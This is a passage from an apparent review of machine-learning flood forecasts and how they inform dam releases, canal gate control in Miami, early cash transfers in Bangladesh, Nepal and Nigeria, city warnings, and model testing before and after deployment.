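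The researchers also turned the forecasts into lake levels. The company's new licences require it to keep each lake within half a foot of a target. If the operators started at the target level and released exactly the forecast inflow, the chance of leaving that range was below 10% for up to three days. When the researchers started the second day from the level the first day's error had left, the chance rose to as much as 25% with the conventional forecast. Dam operators can use this measure directly, and it shows how volume errors carry over from one day to the next.

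The test concentrated on ordinary flows, so it provides little evidence about floods, for which the company already found the official forecasts particularly useful. A planned comparison of schedules ended after about two weeks of data, so the researchers couldn't show whether better forecasts would have earned the company more money.

### Gates and canals in south Florida

Florida's water managers face a similar choice with about 3,500 kilometres of canals. They lower the water before a storm to make room for rain and storm surge, but lowering it too far wastes fresh water and can hinder irrigation and boats. According to Nicoletti, in *New AI flood model gives water managers up-to-the-minute decision-making tool*, conventional simulations can take close to an hour. A learned model can test a scenario in seconds.

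Shi (2025), in *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems*, used this speed to generate gate and pump settings as well as forecasts. The system has two neural networks and was tested on canals around the Miami River. Shi first trained one network, the evaluator, on hourly records to predict water levels for the next 24 hours from past conditions, future rain and tide, and planned gate and pump settings. Shi then fixed the evaluator's weights and trained the second network, the manager, to produce the settings.

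During training, the manager produces a schedule and the evaluator predicts the resulting water level $h$, in feet. The penalty is

$$L = c_1 \sum \max(h - 3.5,\, 0)^2 + c_2 \sum \min(h,\, 0)^2$$

The first term penalises levels above the flood mark of 3.5 feet, and the second penalises levels below zero, which waste water. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the relative importance of the two terms. The training algorithm traces the penalty back through the evaluator to calculate how each gate and pump setting should change, then adjusts the manager's weights.

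The table shows results at one station for roughly the last two years of the record.

| Method | Hours above 3.5 feet | Hours below 0 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Actual operation | 96 | 1,346 |
| Genetic algorithm with the learned evaluator | 86 | 454 |
| Learned manager | 22 | 299 |

The learned manager produced its schedules for the whole test in 4.9 seconds. Shi estimated that the genetic algorithm, which searches by trying and recombining many schedules, would take 30 hours.

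#### When the future rain is already known

Shi gave the manager the rain and tide that the gauges later recorded, but the staff who operated the real gates had only forecasts. Part of the improvement in the table therefore comes from perfect foresight. For example, the manager could open the gates hours before an unforecast thunderstorm flooded the canals, while a real operator would have had no reason to.

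Tides are largely predictable, but rain is much less so, although Shi describes both as reliably predictable. Even at Lake Mendocino, in a region and season where American rain forecasts are at their best, forecasts explained 83% of the variation in daily rain one day ahead and 39% five days ahead.

Zheng and colleagues tested learned models on Miami-Dade's canals using a statistical rain forecast instead of recorded rain. They assumed that surge and gate settings would stay as they were when the forecast began. The best model in each test period modestly outperformed a forecast of unchanged water levels, with a median NSE of 0.81 against 0.76 in 2019 and 0.79 against 0.70 in 2022, a period that included Hurricanes Ian and Nicole. However, two of the four models did worse than the no-change forecast in 2022. Shi's system needs the same kind of test, with archived rain forecasts in place of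 recorded rain.

#### When one system predicts and recommends

The levels in the last two rows of Shi's table are predictions by the evaluator, the network used to train the manager. Nobody measured them in a canal or checked them with a conventional simulation. The results also cover only the first hour of each 24-hour schedule. Each schedule appears to start from recorded water levels rather than the levels that the manager's earlier decisions would have produced.

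The evaluator was accurate on past operations. It predicted 100 hours above the flood mark when the gauges recorded 96, and its average error was 0.04 feet, compared with 0.17 for the conventional model. But the manager has to find settings that the operators did not use. If the evaluator overestimates how much water a pump can move against a high tide, the manager will learn to leave the water high and rely on the pump, because the evaluator predicts a safe level. Training the manager to lower the penalty therefore tends to steer it towards the evaluator's mistakes. The learned models that missed the effect of gates and pumps on Zheng and colleagues' simulated coast show that this risk is realistic.

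When one system supplies both the flood forecast and the gate plan, the same error produces the wrong gate setting and a prediction that the setting will work. The operators then see two results that agree and have less reason to question either. When a separate forecast is wrong, they may notice that it conflicts with their own plan.

A water agency could reduce this risk by running the chosen schedule through a conventional model before using it. This check would take about an hour because it needs only one simulation, while a search needs many. The conventional model was less accurate on past water levels, but it calculates the effect of a gate from physical laws, so it is unlikely to share the evaluator's mistakes.

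At Lake Mendocino, the National Weather Service forecasts the inflow, Sonoma Water uses the forecast to recommend a release, and the Army Corps of Engineers decides whether to make it.

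## Evacuations, public warnings and early cash

Emergency planners have fewer chances to correct a decision than dam operators, who can usually release more water the next day if they release too little. People on the road when the water rises may be in more danger than if they had left early or stayed upstairs, and aid money spent on a flood that never comes is not available for the next one.

### What planners can do with the time they have

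An action helps only if people can finish it before the water arrives. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) describes a window between the least time an action needs and the longest lead time at which the forecast can still be trusted. Some hazards have no such window. Until recently, this was mostly true of tropical cyclones, which often leave aid agencies only two or three days. The agencies opened a short window by putting their plans into action faster. They could also have acted on less certain forecasts, but that would have led to more false alarms.

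| Lead time | Useful steps | Error that does the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | Check lists of people at risk, move supplies, put staff on standby | A missed flood |
| Three days | Pay out cash, harvest early, move animals, store food and fodder | A false alarm, or a peak forecast too low |
| One day | Open shelters, evacuate homes and hospitals | A peak in the wrong place or at the wrong hour |
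| A few hours | Close roads, start pumps, move upstairs | A warning that comes too late |

Most steps taken seven days before a possible flood are cheap and easy to undo, so a false alarm does little harm. Missing a flood does more harm because the later steps then start late. Thompson and Gibbins suggest using low-confidence triggers for these early steps. Machine-learning forecasts tend to miss floods seven days ahead, so planners who wait for the central forecast to cross the flood threshold will often start late.

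Bangladesh's national flood centre gives about three days' notice. According to Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike*, families use the time to collect hay, harvest crops, move chickens and goats to higher ground and store dry food. A farmer who cuts rice early for a flood that never comes loses part of the crop. If the forecast is too low, people may move their animals to ground that then floods.

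A day before a flood, the hour of the peak starts to matter for evacuation. Google's model gives only daily averages, so a flood forecast for Friday could peak at 1 a.m. or at 11 p.m. If a town needs ten hours to evacuate, everyone has to leave on Thursday for a 1 a.m. peak, but they could wait for another forecast and leave on Friday morning for an 11 p.m. peak. Planners who have only the daily figure must assume the earlier time.

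When a flood is only a few hours away, evacuating may be more dangerous than staying. Tran and colleagues cite evidence that most people who die in floods are travelling outdoors, while few are sheltering inside. The right advice can therefore change from "leave" to "go upstairs" as the water approaches, and an evacuation warning that would have saved people earlier may put them on a flooding road if it comes late.

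### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Planners often worry that people who have left home for nothing will stay put next time, but evidence from floods is thin.

Thompson and Gibbins surveyed 28 people who design, run or evaluate early-aid schemes and interviewed six more. Eight of them described occasions when a scheme had acted wrongly or failed to act, and three of the eight said that such errors erode trust in the long run. The researchers warn that the sample may not be representative. The participants were also professionals describing their own schemes, and they were concerned partly with the trust of donors and officials. The researchers did not measure whether any resident ignored a later warning.

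The practitioners blamed missed floods as well as false alarms for damaging trust. A higher trigger reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so it won't necessarily protect trust.

Measuring how people respond to warnings remains an unsolved problem, according to a synthesis of views from more than 350 participants in World Meteorological Organization workshops, which Tran and colleagues cite. They also point to disasters in which distrust of past warnings does not seem to have been the main problem. In the 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium, people who evacuated relied mainly on neighbours and on what they could see for themselves. After floods killed 183 people in southern Brazil in 2024, the national disaster centre judged the forecasts adequate and blamed poor communication of the risk and failures to get warnings to residents.

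Under Google's own scoring rules, version 1 of its model issued about as many warnings of ten-year floods as there were such floods, so by a rough calculation, someone who lives by an average river for 30 years would receive about three. If errors are independent, the chance that all three are false is 31% at the model's precision of 32%, and would be under 2% at a precision of 75%. Even if a single false alarm does little harm, residents who have received only three warnings, all false, have good reason to doubt the next one.

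A good study of the effect would compare similar towns that received the same warning, one where the river flooded and one where it stopped just short, and record how many people in each left after the next warning. Even this comparison would mix two effects, because people in the flooded town would have learned what a flood is like as well as that the warnings can be right.

Thompson and Gibbins object to the term "false alarm" because it implies that somebody made a mistake. If an agency acts when the chance of flooding is 75%, and the probabilities are right, about one action in four will not be followed by a flood. An agency that explains this beforehand should find those actions easier to defend, though Thompson and Gibbins did not test this.

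### Cash that a forecast releases

In most disasters, aid agencies assess the damage, raise money and then help, which can take months. In anticipatory action, they agree on the trigger, the plan and the money in advance, and pay out when a forecast reaches the trigger. This approach is still rare, receiving less than half a percent of humanitarian funding according to *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026).

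Economists have measured how early cash affected households in several floods. The table shows which forecast triggered the payments and when the money arrived. GloFAS is a conventional model, not a machine-learning one.

| Programme | Forecast behind the trigger | When the early cash arrived | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2020 | GloFAS and the national flood centre | Three days before the forecast peak for most households | Similar households without cash |
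| Nepal, 2022 | GloFAS | From two days after the peak | Same cash about six weeks after the peak |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | GloFAS and the national flood centre | From two days before the peak | Same cash one or two months after the peak |
| North-east Nigeria, results published in 2023 | "Climate data risk thresholds" | Before the flood | Same cash after the flood |
| Kogi, Nigeria, 2024 | Google's Flood Hub | 15 to 53 days before the peak for most people | None |

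The Kogi programme is the only one known for certain to have used a machine-learning river model, and it has no comparison group. The other studies are evidence about early cash, but they don't show that a machine-learning forecast was accurate.

#### Bangladesh, July 2020

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two triggers that the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) used on the Jamuna River in the 2020 monsoon. Both depended on forecasts for a single gauge, at Bahadurabad. The first required a more than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the flow would stay above the five-year flood for three days. It was reached on 4 July, and WFP began telephoning households to check their details. The second required a forecast, five days ahead, of water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. It was reached on 11 July and committed WFP to paying.

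WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' food spending, through their mobile-phone accounts. More than half received the money on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak, and others on 15 and 16 July. The last payments went out on 18 and 30 July, after the peak at the gauge. But the water peaked later in many villages, most often on 22 July, and on average the cash arrived seven days before the local peak. In 2019, similar payments arrived 100 days after that year's peak.

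WFP's two-step trigger saved time. It needed three days from the second trigger to hand out the cash, because it had started checking its lists a week earlier and could pay by phone. Gros reports that in the same season the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society acted on a GloFAS forecast of 24 June and handed out the same sum between 1 and 4 July, at least a week after the forecast.

The emergency left no time for a randomised trial. WFP had hired only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on its lists without a working bKash account got nothing, and they served as an unplanned comparison group. Pople and colleagues surveyed 9,038 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. The table gives the average without cash, and that average plus the estimated effect of the cash.

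| | No cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action before the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Evacuated members of the household | 30% | 33% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food beforehand | 38% | 42% |
| Lost small livestock | 31% | 28% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The effects are modest but mostly in the same direction. In a later, smaller survey, recipients were also 62% less likely to recall an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. Adults' diets three months later were not significantly better.

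People with working accounts had slightly more schooling than those without. The main results on welfare held among people with no schooling, but the researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood and can't exclude other differences. They also can't tell whether people acted because they had the money or because the payment alerted them to the flood. Only 60% of the households without cash said they had received any early warning, so people may have learned from a sudden payment that a flood was coming.

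Households paid on 30 July did about as well on most measures as those paid on 14 July. If the main benefit were preparation before the peak, the later group should have done clearly worse. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference, and flooding had not yet peaked in a few villages by 30 July. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from having money during a long flood, and providing that does not require a precise forecast of the peak.

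#### The randomised trials

Pople and colleagues compared early cash with no cash, so they could not show whether early cash was better than the same sum paid later. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast Action for Floods*, a study for the World Bank and WFP, which ran the programmes. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to early or late payment. Nepalese households received about $115 and Bangladeshi households about $41.

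A few weeks after the flood, when only the early group had received its cash, that group's food score was 2.4% higher than the late group's, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its score for coping measures such as skipping meals was 6.8% lower, a more certain result. The early group also reported less anxiety and depression and higher life satisfaction. These differences largely disappeared once the late group received its cash.

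The researchers conclude that early payment is a pure gain, because the early group was better off at first and no worse off afterwards. This would be wrong if the late group had a similar period of relief that the surveys missed. That is possible in Nepal, where the second survey came about six weeks after the late payment. It is less likely in Bangladesh, where the second survey came about two weeks after the late payment and the late group was still not ahead.

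The timing in Nepal weakens the evidence that forecasting produced these gains. The trigger was reached on 8 October 2022, the river peaked on the 9th and the first cash arrived on the 11th. An agency that waited for the gauge to show a flood could have paid almost as early if its recipient lists and money were ready. For Bangladesh, the paper gives two dates for the trigger, 18 June and 4 July 2024. The peak was on 6 July, so the warning came either 18 days or two days before it.

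*Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) compared 725 households in north-east Nigeria that were paid before a flood with 725 that were paid the same sum afterwards. The households paid early took more steps to protect themselves and did better on measures of resilience to future shocks, but did not spend significantly more on food or other goods. The International Rescue Committee, an aid agency, ran the programme with support from Google's charitable arm. Google's *Towards a world where no one is surprised by a natural disaster* lists the agency among users of its flood forecasts for early cash, and this trial may be one of those uses.

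#### When the trigger is wrong

In each of these studies the trigger was reached and a flood followed, so the results show the benefit of acting on a correct forecast. Christian and colleagues point out that their trials do not test what happens when a wrong forecast leads to unaffected households receiving money or affected ones missing out. Even in 2020, when the forecast for the gauge was very accurate, 13% of the comparison households on the Jamuna did not report water at or above floor level.

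Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two ways a payment can go wrong. In the first, the probabilities are right but the less likely outcome happens. An agency that pays at a 75% chance of flooding can expect this one time in four and budget for it. In the second, the probabilities are wrong. If the stated 75% is really 50%, twice as many payments will go out without a flood, and the agency will find out only by comparing many past forecasts with what followed. An agency that takes probabilities from Google's model is exposed to the second problem, because the developers have published scores only for a single central forecast.

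A false alarm wastes less with early cash than with an evacuation, because poor households still benefit from the money. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people money without conditions, has called its acceptance of some uncertainty a "no regrets" strategy. However, a false alarm may leave the fund empty when a real flood arrives. If the forecast misses a flood, an agency can still pay households by using a backup trigger based on measured water levels. The cash would then arrive shortly after the peak, as it did in Nepal.

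Preparing for a trigger also costs money when the trigger is never reached. In Turkana, Kenya, eight people from the International Rescue Committee spent six months registering 1,300 households and watching government forecasts for drought or flood, but the trigger was never reached. Labeille and Kirby put the cost at about $112,000, or $86 a household, which is most of the value of one payment in Nepal. If agencies repeated all this work every year for a trigger that is reached one year in five, preparation would cost about $430 per payment. The real cost should be lower because a register lasts more than a season, but keeping a very rare trigger ready is still expensive.

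### GiveDirectly's programme in Kogi

GiveDirectly has used Google's forecasts in Kogi State, Nigeria, one of the most flood-prone parts of West Africa. In its first attempt, in 2022, too few people had enrolled, and it could send money only after major flooding had begun. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes its second attempt.

In May 2024 the charity used Google's data on past floods, measures of wealth and advice from Nigeria's hydrological agency to choose 6 of 41 wards in one district. Floods cut off road access to all 53 communities in these wards. In two weeks 38,000 people enrolled by dialling a short code on their phones, and 18,000 of them gave an address in the chosen wards. Staff phoned these people with questions that a local person could answer, such as the name of the nearest hospital, and then checked in person. About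 4,600 people qualified.

JBA Global Resilience, a flood-risk company, turned Google's river forecasts into maps of the land that would flood. A community met the trigger when 20% of its area was forecast to be under water. Staff checked the forecasts daily and compared them with residents' reports of the water level.

Between 29 August and 6 October, GiveDirectly paid $105 each to 3,250 people. The flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 people, in two wards where staff had stopped to check identities, received their money on 24 October. By the page's dates, about 30% of recipients were paid three days after the peak, although its summary says that over 4,600 people were paid before it.

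Google's forecasts extend seven days, so those behind the early payments could not have predicted the peak, which came at least 15 days later. They must have reflected earlier rises in the river. The payments were still early enough to be useful. Recipients said they had built bamboo rafts to keep food and crops dry, moved children and older people to higher ground, and stocked up on food and medicine.

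GiveDirectly credits residents with catching early floods that "AI alone might have missed". It doesn't say how many floods they caught, or whether the forecasts eventually showed them. This suggests that local observers can fill gaps in a learned forecast, but because the programme combined the two, its results can't show how well the model would have done alone.

All 53 communities flooded in October, but GiveDirectly had picked them because they flood, so even a trigger that fired everywhere in August would have appeared correct. The charity presents the flooding as confirmation that it chose the right places. A better check would compare the dates when the forecast reached 20% in each community with the dates when water covered that much land. GiveDirectly describes its method as more precise than GloFAS but publishes no such comparison for either system.

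Median weekly income reportedly rose from 4,500 naira (about $3) to 10,000 naira. The share of people facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%, and 93% felt better prepared for future floods. But these before-and-after figures have no control group. Incomes and food supplies might have improved anyway as the water fell, and inflation alone can raise income in naira. Recipients also got a second payment of $210 after the flood, so the effect of the early cash can't be separated from that of the later payment. The 1,400 people paid late could have served as a rough comparison group, though they lived in different wards. The flood still caused serious harm, and 63% of recipients reported smaller harvests and 51% reported damaged homes.

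Enrolling by phone saved at least $80,000 in field staff costs but made it harder to reach the poorest. In a 2016 survey, about 85% of rural people in Kogi owned or could use a mobile phone. The rest are likely to be the most vulnerable. Some people had to climb trees or roofs to get a signal when staff called. Only about one in eight of those who enrolled received money, and GiveDirectly acknowledges that excluding people without explaining why damages trust.

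In Adamawa, another Nigerian state, Google's forecasts also trigger steps such as preparing shelters, under a programme of the UN's humanitarian office. *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google's AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience* (Matias, 2026) describes the programme but gives no results.

### The trial planned for Gaibandha

In 2025 GiveDirectly announced a randomised trial for the 2026 flood season in and around Gaibandha, in northern Bangladesh. Rest of World reported that it would cover more than 100,000 families in four groups: one would receive $85 before a flood, one the same amount afterwards, one only a warning, and one nothing. The charity would act when Google's model forecast that more than half of a village would flood, after checking the forecast against the national flood centre's river gauges.

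The warning-only group could let this trial separate the effect of the cash from that of the warning, which Pople and colleagues could not do. One farmer on an island in the Jamuna told Rest of World that with cash he would store food and strengthen his house, but with only a forecast he would talk to his family and neighbours and do what he could.

No results from a 2026 trial appear to have been published. The BRAC Institute of Governance and Development (BIGD), a Bangladeshi research centre, lists what is probably the same project as ongoing, with findings forthcoming. BIGD's *Improved Early Action Through Precise Targeting, Timely Cash and Early Warning* describes 8,000 households in three groups, all of which get a warning, so the trial could measure the effect of cash but not of the warning. *Work in progress*, by Zizzamia, one of the researchers, gives the size as about 20,000 households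 and also reports no results.

Trials like this also depend on a flood coming at the right time. In 2025 the usual July floods did not reach the island that Rest of World visited. Farmers planted in early September, and then heavy rain drowned the crops.

In 2026 the Bangladeshi government, the World Bank and WFP arranged flood payments for 100,229 households in Gaibandha and two other districts, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Ready before the river rises*. This scheme is separate from the trial but operates in the same area. Insurance covers larger floods, up to $6 million or about $60 a household, and a government fund covers smaller ones. If the two programmes reach the same villages, families in the trial's no-cash group may receive money anyway, which would make the effect of early cash look smaller.

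### Warning systems for cities

City floods leave much less time to act than floods on the Jamuna. In July 2026 the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh announced City Flood Alert, which starts in Vijayawada, where the Budameru stream has a long history of flooding. Srikanth (2026), in *AI-powered early flood alert system to shield cities in AP*, reports that the system gives a 48-hour outlook for heavy rain and up to six hours' warning of flash floods. Engineers mapped the ground ward by ward from satellite images and gave the model nearly 30 years of flood data so that it can simulate where water will collect. It also identifies drains that silt is likely to block.

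The alerts go to the state's disaster agency, whose officials advise the city and its ward staff. The hours of warning can be used to clear culverts, position pumps, divert traffic and move people out of low-lying areas. Clearing a drain needlessly does little harm, so the system may be useful for maintenance even if its flood warnings are often wrong. Evacuations need much better accuracy, because an error of half a metre in the height map could put the predicted flooding in the wrong street.

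The system builds on Flood Astra, a model that researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar piloted in Gurugram, near Delhi. The announcement gives no figures for hits, misses or false alarms from that pilot or from past floods in Vijayawada. The engineers could rerun the model on past Budameru floods, using the rain forecasts available at the time.

In November 2026, Dublin announced a system that will issue alerts up to 21 hours before severe weather. According to The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026), the system's developers used a decade of city council data. A record that short may contain few or no severe floods for many streets. Dublin does not appear to have published test results.

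## What should be tested before and during use

Dublin and Andhra Pradesh announced their flood-warning systems without publishing any test results. Officials who rely on such a system need assurance, meaning evidence, gathered and reviewed before and during use, that the system is fit for a stated purpose. Researchers have tried most of the useful tests on at least one learned flood model, but no developer appears to have published the full set of results for any model.

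### From research to deployment

Li and colleagues propose four steps for any model that will inform real decisions. Developers build the model following good modelling practice, evaluate it, test it in the setting where it will run, and only then deploy it. Independent reviewers should check the work throughout. In the evaluation, developers should choose scores that fit the operational need, check how much those scores depend on the developers' own assumptions, and compare the model with what users have now.

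The four steps match a scale of technology readiness levels. NASA devised the original scale to track how close spacecraft hardware was to flight, and Lavin and colleagues adapted it for machine learning in 2022, with levels from 0 to 9. The table adds a flood-model example for each stage.

| Levels | Stage | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Research | A team trains a network on past weather and shows that it can predict river flow |
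| 3 to 5 | Prototyping | The team scores it on rivers and years that it kept out of training |
| 6 to 8 | Productization | The model runs every day on live data inside a flood service, which does not yet rely on it |
| 9 | Deployment | The service issues warnings from it |

Li and colleagues don't assign Google's model a level. Their re-scoring belongs to the evaluation step because they used archived nowcasts and did not test the model in a flood service.

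Readiness, like reliability, depends on the action a warning will prompt. The scale sets no minimum standard for floods, but the cost-loss ratio can provide one because it gives the lowest precision at which acting on a warning is worth the cost.

### Counting floods as users will

Developers usually score floods at standard return periods, but many users act on other thresholds. In Bangladesh, the World Food Programme committed its money when the forecast water level reached 0.85 metres above the danger level at one gauge. A test for that programme should count hits and false alarms at exactly that level and at the lead time the programme uses. Google's model predicts flow, which must be converted into water level, so the score should include errors from that conversion. According to the World Meteorological Organization's guidelines on checking river forecasts (WMO, 2025), flood services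 often put river levels first because levels determine when water reaches a critical height.

The developers should then vary each scoring choice and check how the score changes. Testing every combination of two threshold rules, three timing windows and three flood sizes would give 18 scores. Li and colleagues varied the thresholds and the timing window for Google's model, and Taccari and colleagues varied the thresholds for ECMWF's AIFL.

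A change in the score matters if it would change someone's decision. For two-year floods, AIFL's precision was 84% with its own thresholds and 41% with measured ones. An action that costs 30% of the loss it prevents is worth taking at either precision. One that costs 60% is worth taking only at 84%, so the user has to work out which thresholds match how the warnings will be issued.

WMO's guidelines describe five qualities of a forecast:

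- accuracy, or how close it comes to what happened
- bias, a steady error in one direction
- reliability, another word for calibration
- resolution, the ability to tell different outcomes apart
- sharpness, how narrow the forecast range is

A sharp forecast, one with a narrow range, is useful only if it is reliable, because a narrow range that usually misses the river's actual level or flow is worse than a wide one. WMO advises services to decide what they want to learn before they choose a score, and does not prescribe one method for all of them.

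### Choosing a fair rival

For a river in southern Germany, the best existing alternative to an AI model might be LARSIM, a conventional model that flood agencies in Germany, France, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland use. Both models should get the same archived weather forecasts. Otherwise, the test would partly compare the weather services that produced the forecasts.

Bertoli, Schröter and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting*, combined two methods based on decision trees and compared the combined model with the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), the official system for the continent, in 857 central European basins. They report that their model detected 87% of peak flows, with a false-alarm rate of 13%, and that it had fewer false alarms and smaller errors in peak height than EFAS.

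However, their model forecast only one six-hour step ahead and used measured rain and recent river flow. A no-change forecast is hard to beat at such short range, so the test needs one as a second benchmark. EFAS is designed to give longer notice of floods on large rivers that cross borders, and Bertoli and colleagues acknowledge that it suits small and medium basins less well. Their result supports using their model for the next six hours but has little bearing on five-day warnings.

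A mapping error can also make a comparison unfair to a rival model. Global models predict flow on a grid or a simplified river map, so researchers must match each gauge to a point on it. If a gauge stands on a tributary that drains 300 square kilometres, but the researcher picks the main river beside it, which drains 9,000, the rival's forecast will be roughly thirty times too high.

Cohen and colleagues matched gauges to GEOGLOWS by comparing basin outlines, and rejected a match if the two outlines shared less than 80% of the total area they covered. Bertoli and colleagues took the EFAS grid cell with the highest flow in each basin and checked for mismatches by hand. Developers should publish their matches, because a hydrologist who knows the rivers could spot a wrong one quickly.

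### Keeping the test out of the training data

A model can do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Excluding only the test year from training is not quite enough to prevent this, so Google's researchers also excluded the years on either side.

Taccari and colleagues calculated AIFL's published scores on years withheld from training, but for rivers the model had been trained on. Many records in their dataset end by 2018 or 2019, and splitting the remaining rivers into training and test groups would have left too few to represent the world. They did withhold 50 rivers when choosing the size of the network, but they consider that sample too small for firm conclusions.

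Holding a river out of training is not a valid test if the same river is still in the training data under another name. Caravan contains such duplicates because its national collections overlap. Taccari and colleagues compared every pair of basin outlines and flagged the pairs that shared at least 70% of the smaller basin's area. Where the two flow records were also nearly identical, with a KGE of at least 0.95, they kept only one. They removed 2,007 of 22,371 gauges this way. If a developer leaves such pairs in and divides the gauges at random into ten groups, the two copies will land in different groups nine times out of ten, and the model will train on a river that is counted as ungauged in the test. Cohen and colleagues combined Caravan with two other collections and do not describe a check for duplicates.

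Developers also need a separate set of rivers or years for choosing the network's settings, such as its size. If they choose the settings that do best on the test data, the test score will overstate the network's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues chose version 2's settings in an experiment that their paper leaves out, so readers can't tell whether it used the test basins.

Which rivers to leave out of training and save for testing depends on how the model will be used. For example, a service that wants forecasts for ungauged rivers in Nigeria should ask for a model trained without any Nigerian rivers, then test it on the Nigerian rivers that have gauges.

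### Reforecasts and public archives

Testing a model on reforecasts is fairer than testing it on observed rainfall, but only if researchers keep the flaws found in live data. Agencies often correct gauge readings after a flood, so a model tested on the corrected readings will look more accurate than it will be during a real flood.

Along with version 2, Google released the Google Runoff Reanalysis and Reforecast dataset, which contains past simulations and reforecasts for about a million locations. Cohen and colleagues did not use it in their paper, but published it so that people with local flow records could check the forecasts almost anywhere in the world. Eight years of reforecasts for a single river would include only one or two five-year floods, but a national service with 50 gauges would expect about 80, which is enough for a rough estimate of precision and recall at the lead time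 it needs.

Google's earlier release of version 1's outputs allowed Li and colleagues to re-score them and ECMWF to compare them with AIFL. Outsiders can't yet do the same for AIFL with the materials listed in its paper, which cover only the input datasets. Google has been more open than most, which is partly why its errors are better documented.

The most useful archive would contain every forecast as issued, at every lead time, with the model version, the flood thresholds and the full probability distribution. The full distribution is needed because a central forecast alone is not enough to check calibration.

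### Missing data and record rain

Developers can test for missing data by rerunning past floods with one input removed at a time and counting how many warnings disappear. Nobody appears to have published such a test for version 2 of Google's model. If the random gaps in its training were independent, two particular inputs were missing together only 1% of the time, so its training included few examples of two weather feeds failing at once.

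Cohen and colleagues trained a copy of version 2 without GraphCast. Its median NSE at seven days on gauged rivers was 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the full model, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy would be lost without that feed. The full model might score below 0.50 with the feed down, because it relied on GraphCast for most of its training. The test should also include inputs that are wrong but look normal, such as a rain feed that keeps repeating yesterday's values, because the model cannot skip an input that nobody has marked as missing.

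Baste and colleagues have shown how to test a model on record rain. An extra 100 millimetres of rain on a basin of 1,000 square kilometres is 100 million cubic metres of water. If the ground is already soaked, most of that should pass the gauge over the following days. If adding the extra rain raises the model's total predicted flow by only 10 million cubic metres, the model is leaving out water that would really be in the river. Li and colleagues also want tests outside the range of the training data, and cite a 2026 study by Bayati, Ameli and Razavi that found LSTMs departing from basic principles of how river basins respond.

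### A silent season

Before relying on a new model, a flood service can run it beside the existing one for a season without issuing warnings from it. Staff save each forecast with its arrival time, and nobody may change it afterwards. The trial can reveal late data, dates shifted by a time zone, forecasts attached to the wrong river and staff who misread the output. Tests on archived data usually miss these problems because researchers have already cleaned the data.

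A season of running the model without issuing warnings can't show how well it predicts rare floods. Any one river has an 80% chance of having no five-year flood in a given year. A service with 50 rivers would expect about ten such floods a year, but might have none in a dry year and thirty in a wet one. The service therefore needs reforecasts to measure skill and a live trial to check whether the system works in its own office.

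The US Bureau of Reclamation's two-year trial at 20 sites is the closest example of this for a learned river model in use. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* describes two related projects. In Malawi, forecasters run a Norwegian AI weather model, compare its output with their existing forecasts and judge whether it helps with early warnings. WMO also completed a pilot of AI river forecasting with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. The four countries have very different climates and rivers, which makes the pilot more informative than the Czech trial alone, but WMO's description includes no scores.

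### After the launch

Live verification means comparing each forecast with what the river did, soon after it happened. WMO's guidelines include examples of services in Canada and Australia that do this in real time.

It takes a while to discover that a warning system is worse than its developers promised. Suppose they promised that half of all warnings would be right, but only two of the first ten are. If the promise were true, a result that bad or worse would happen about 5% of the time, so ten warnings are roughly enough to raise serious doubt. A system that warns of five-year floods on one river might take 50 years to issue ten warnings. Services should therefore pool results from all their rivers and also check how the system performs on ordinary high water, which comes several times a year and may reveal a problem much earlier.

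#### When an input or a model changes

Forecasts can change suddenly when a weather centre upgrades its model or a developer releases a new version. The service should run the old and new versions on the same dates before switching.

An average score can hide large changes on individual rivers. When Taccari and colleagues retrained AIFL from different random starting points, the median KGE hardly changed, but the KGE on a typical river had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the retrained copies. When they repeated only the fine-tuning stage, the standard deviation was about 0.02. Even routine retraining on the same data can therefore make forecasts noticeably worse in one town and better in another.

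When the model is updated, the flood thresholds need recalculating too. If the threshold is 800 cubic metres per second and the new version's predictions run 10% higher, the service will start issuing warnings at flows the old version would have predicted as only about 730. People would get more false alarms even if the new version tracked the river's flow more closely.

#### A fallback

A service needs a fallback for when its model fails, and a second model is one option. Taccari and colleagues found that AIFL had a KGE below zero at 125 of 1,218 gauges. Google's model also did poorly at 44 of these, but it had moderate to high skill at the other 81. On rivers with flow records, a service can tell which model is better, so having access to both could help it avoid many of the worst failures.

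Both river models use ECMWF's weather forecasts, so if those forecasts miss a storm, both models may miss the flood. Upstream gauges and local observers are a more independent fallback, though they give less notice. The service should practise switching to this fallback and announce when the system is down, so that residents don't assume they are safe because they have received no warning.

#### A record of misses

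False alarms are easy to record because the service knows when it issued a warning. It learns of a missed flood only if somebody reports it, so a service that reviews only its own warnings will overestimate its reliability. On ungauged rivers, staff will have to collect flood dates from residents, local newspapers, road closures and fire-service call-outs. For each missed flood, they should save the forecasts at every lead time and the weather data behind them, so they can work out whether the rain forecast, the river model or the warning threshold was at fault.

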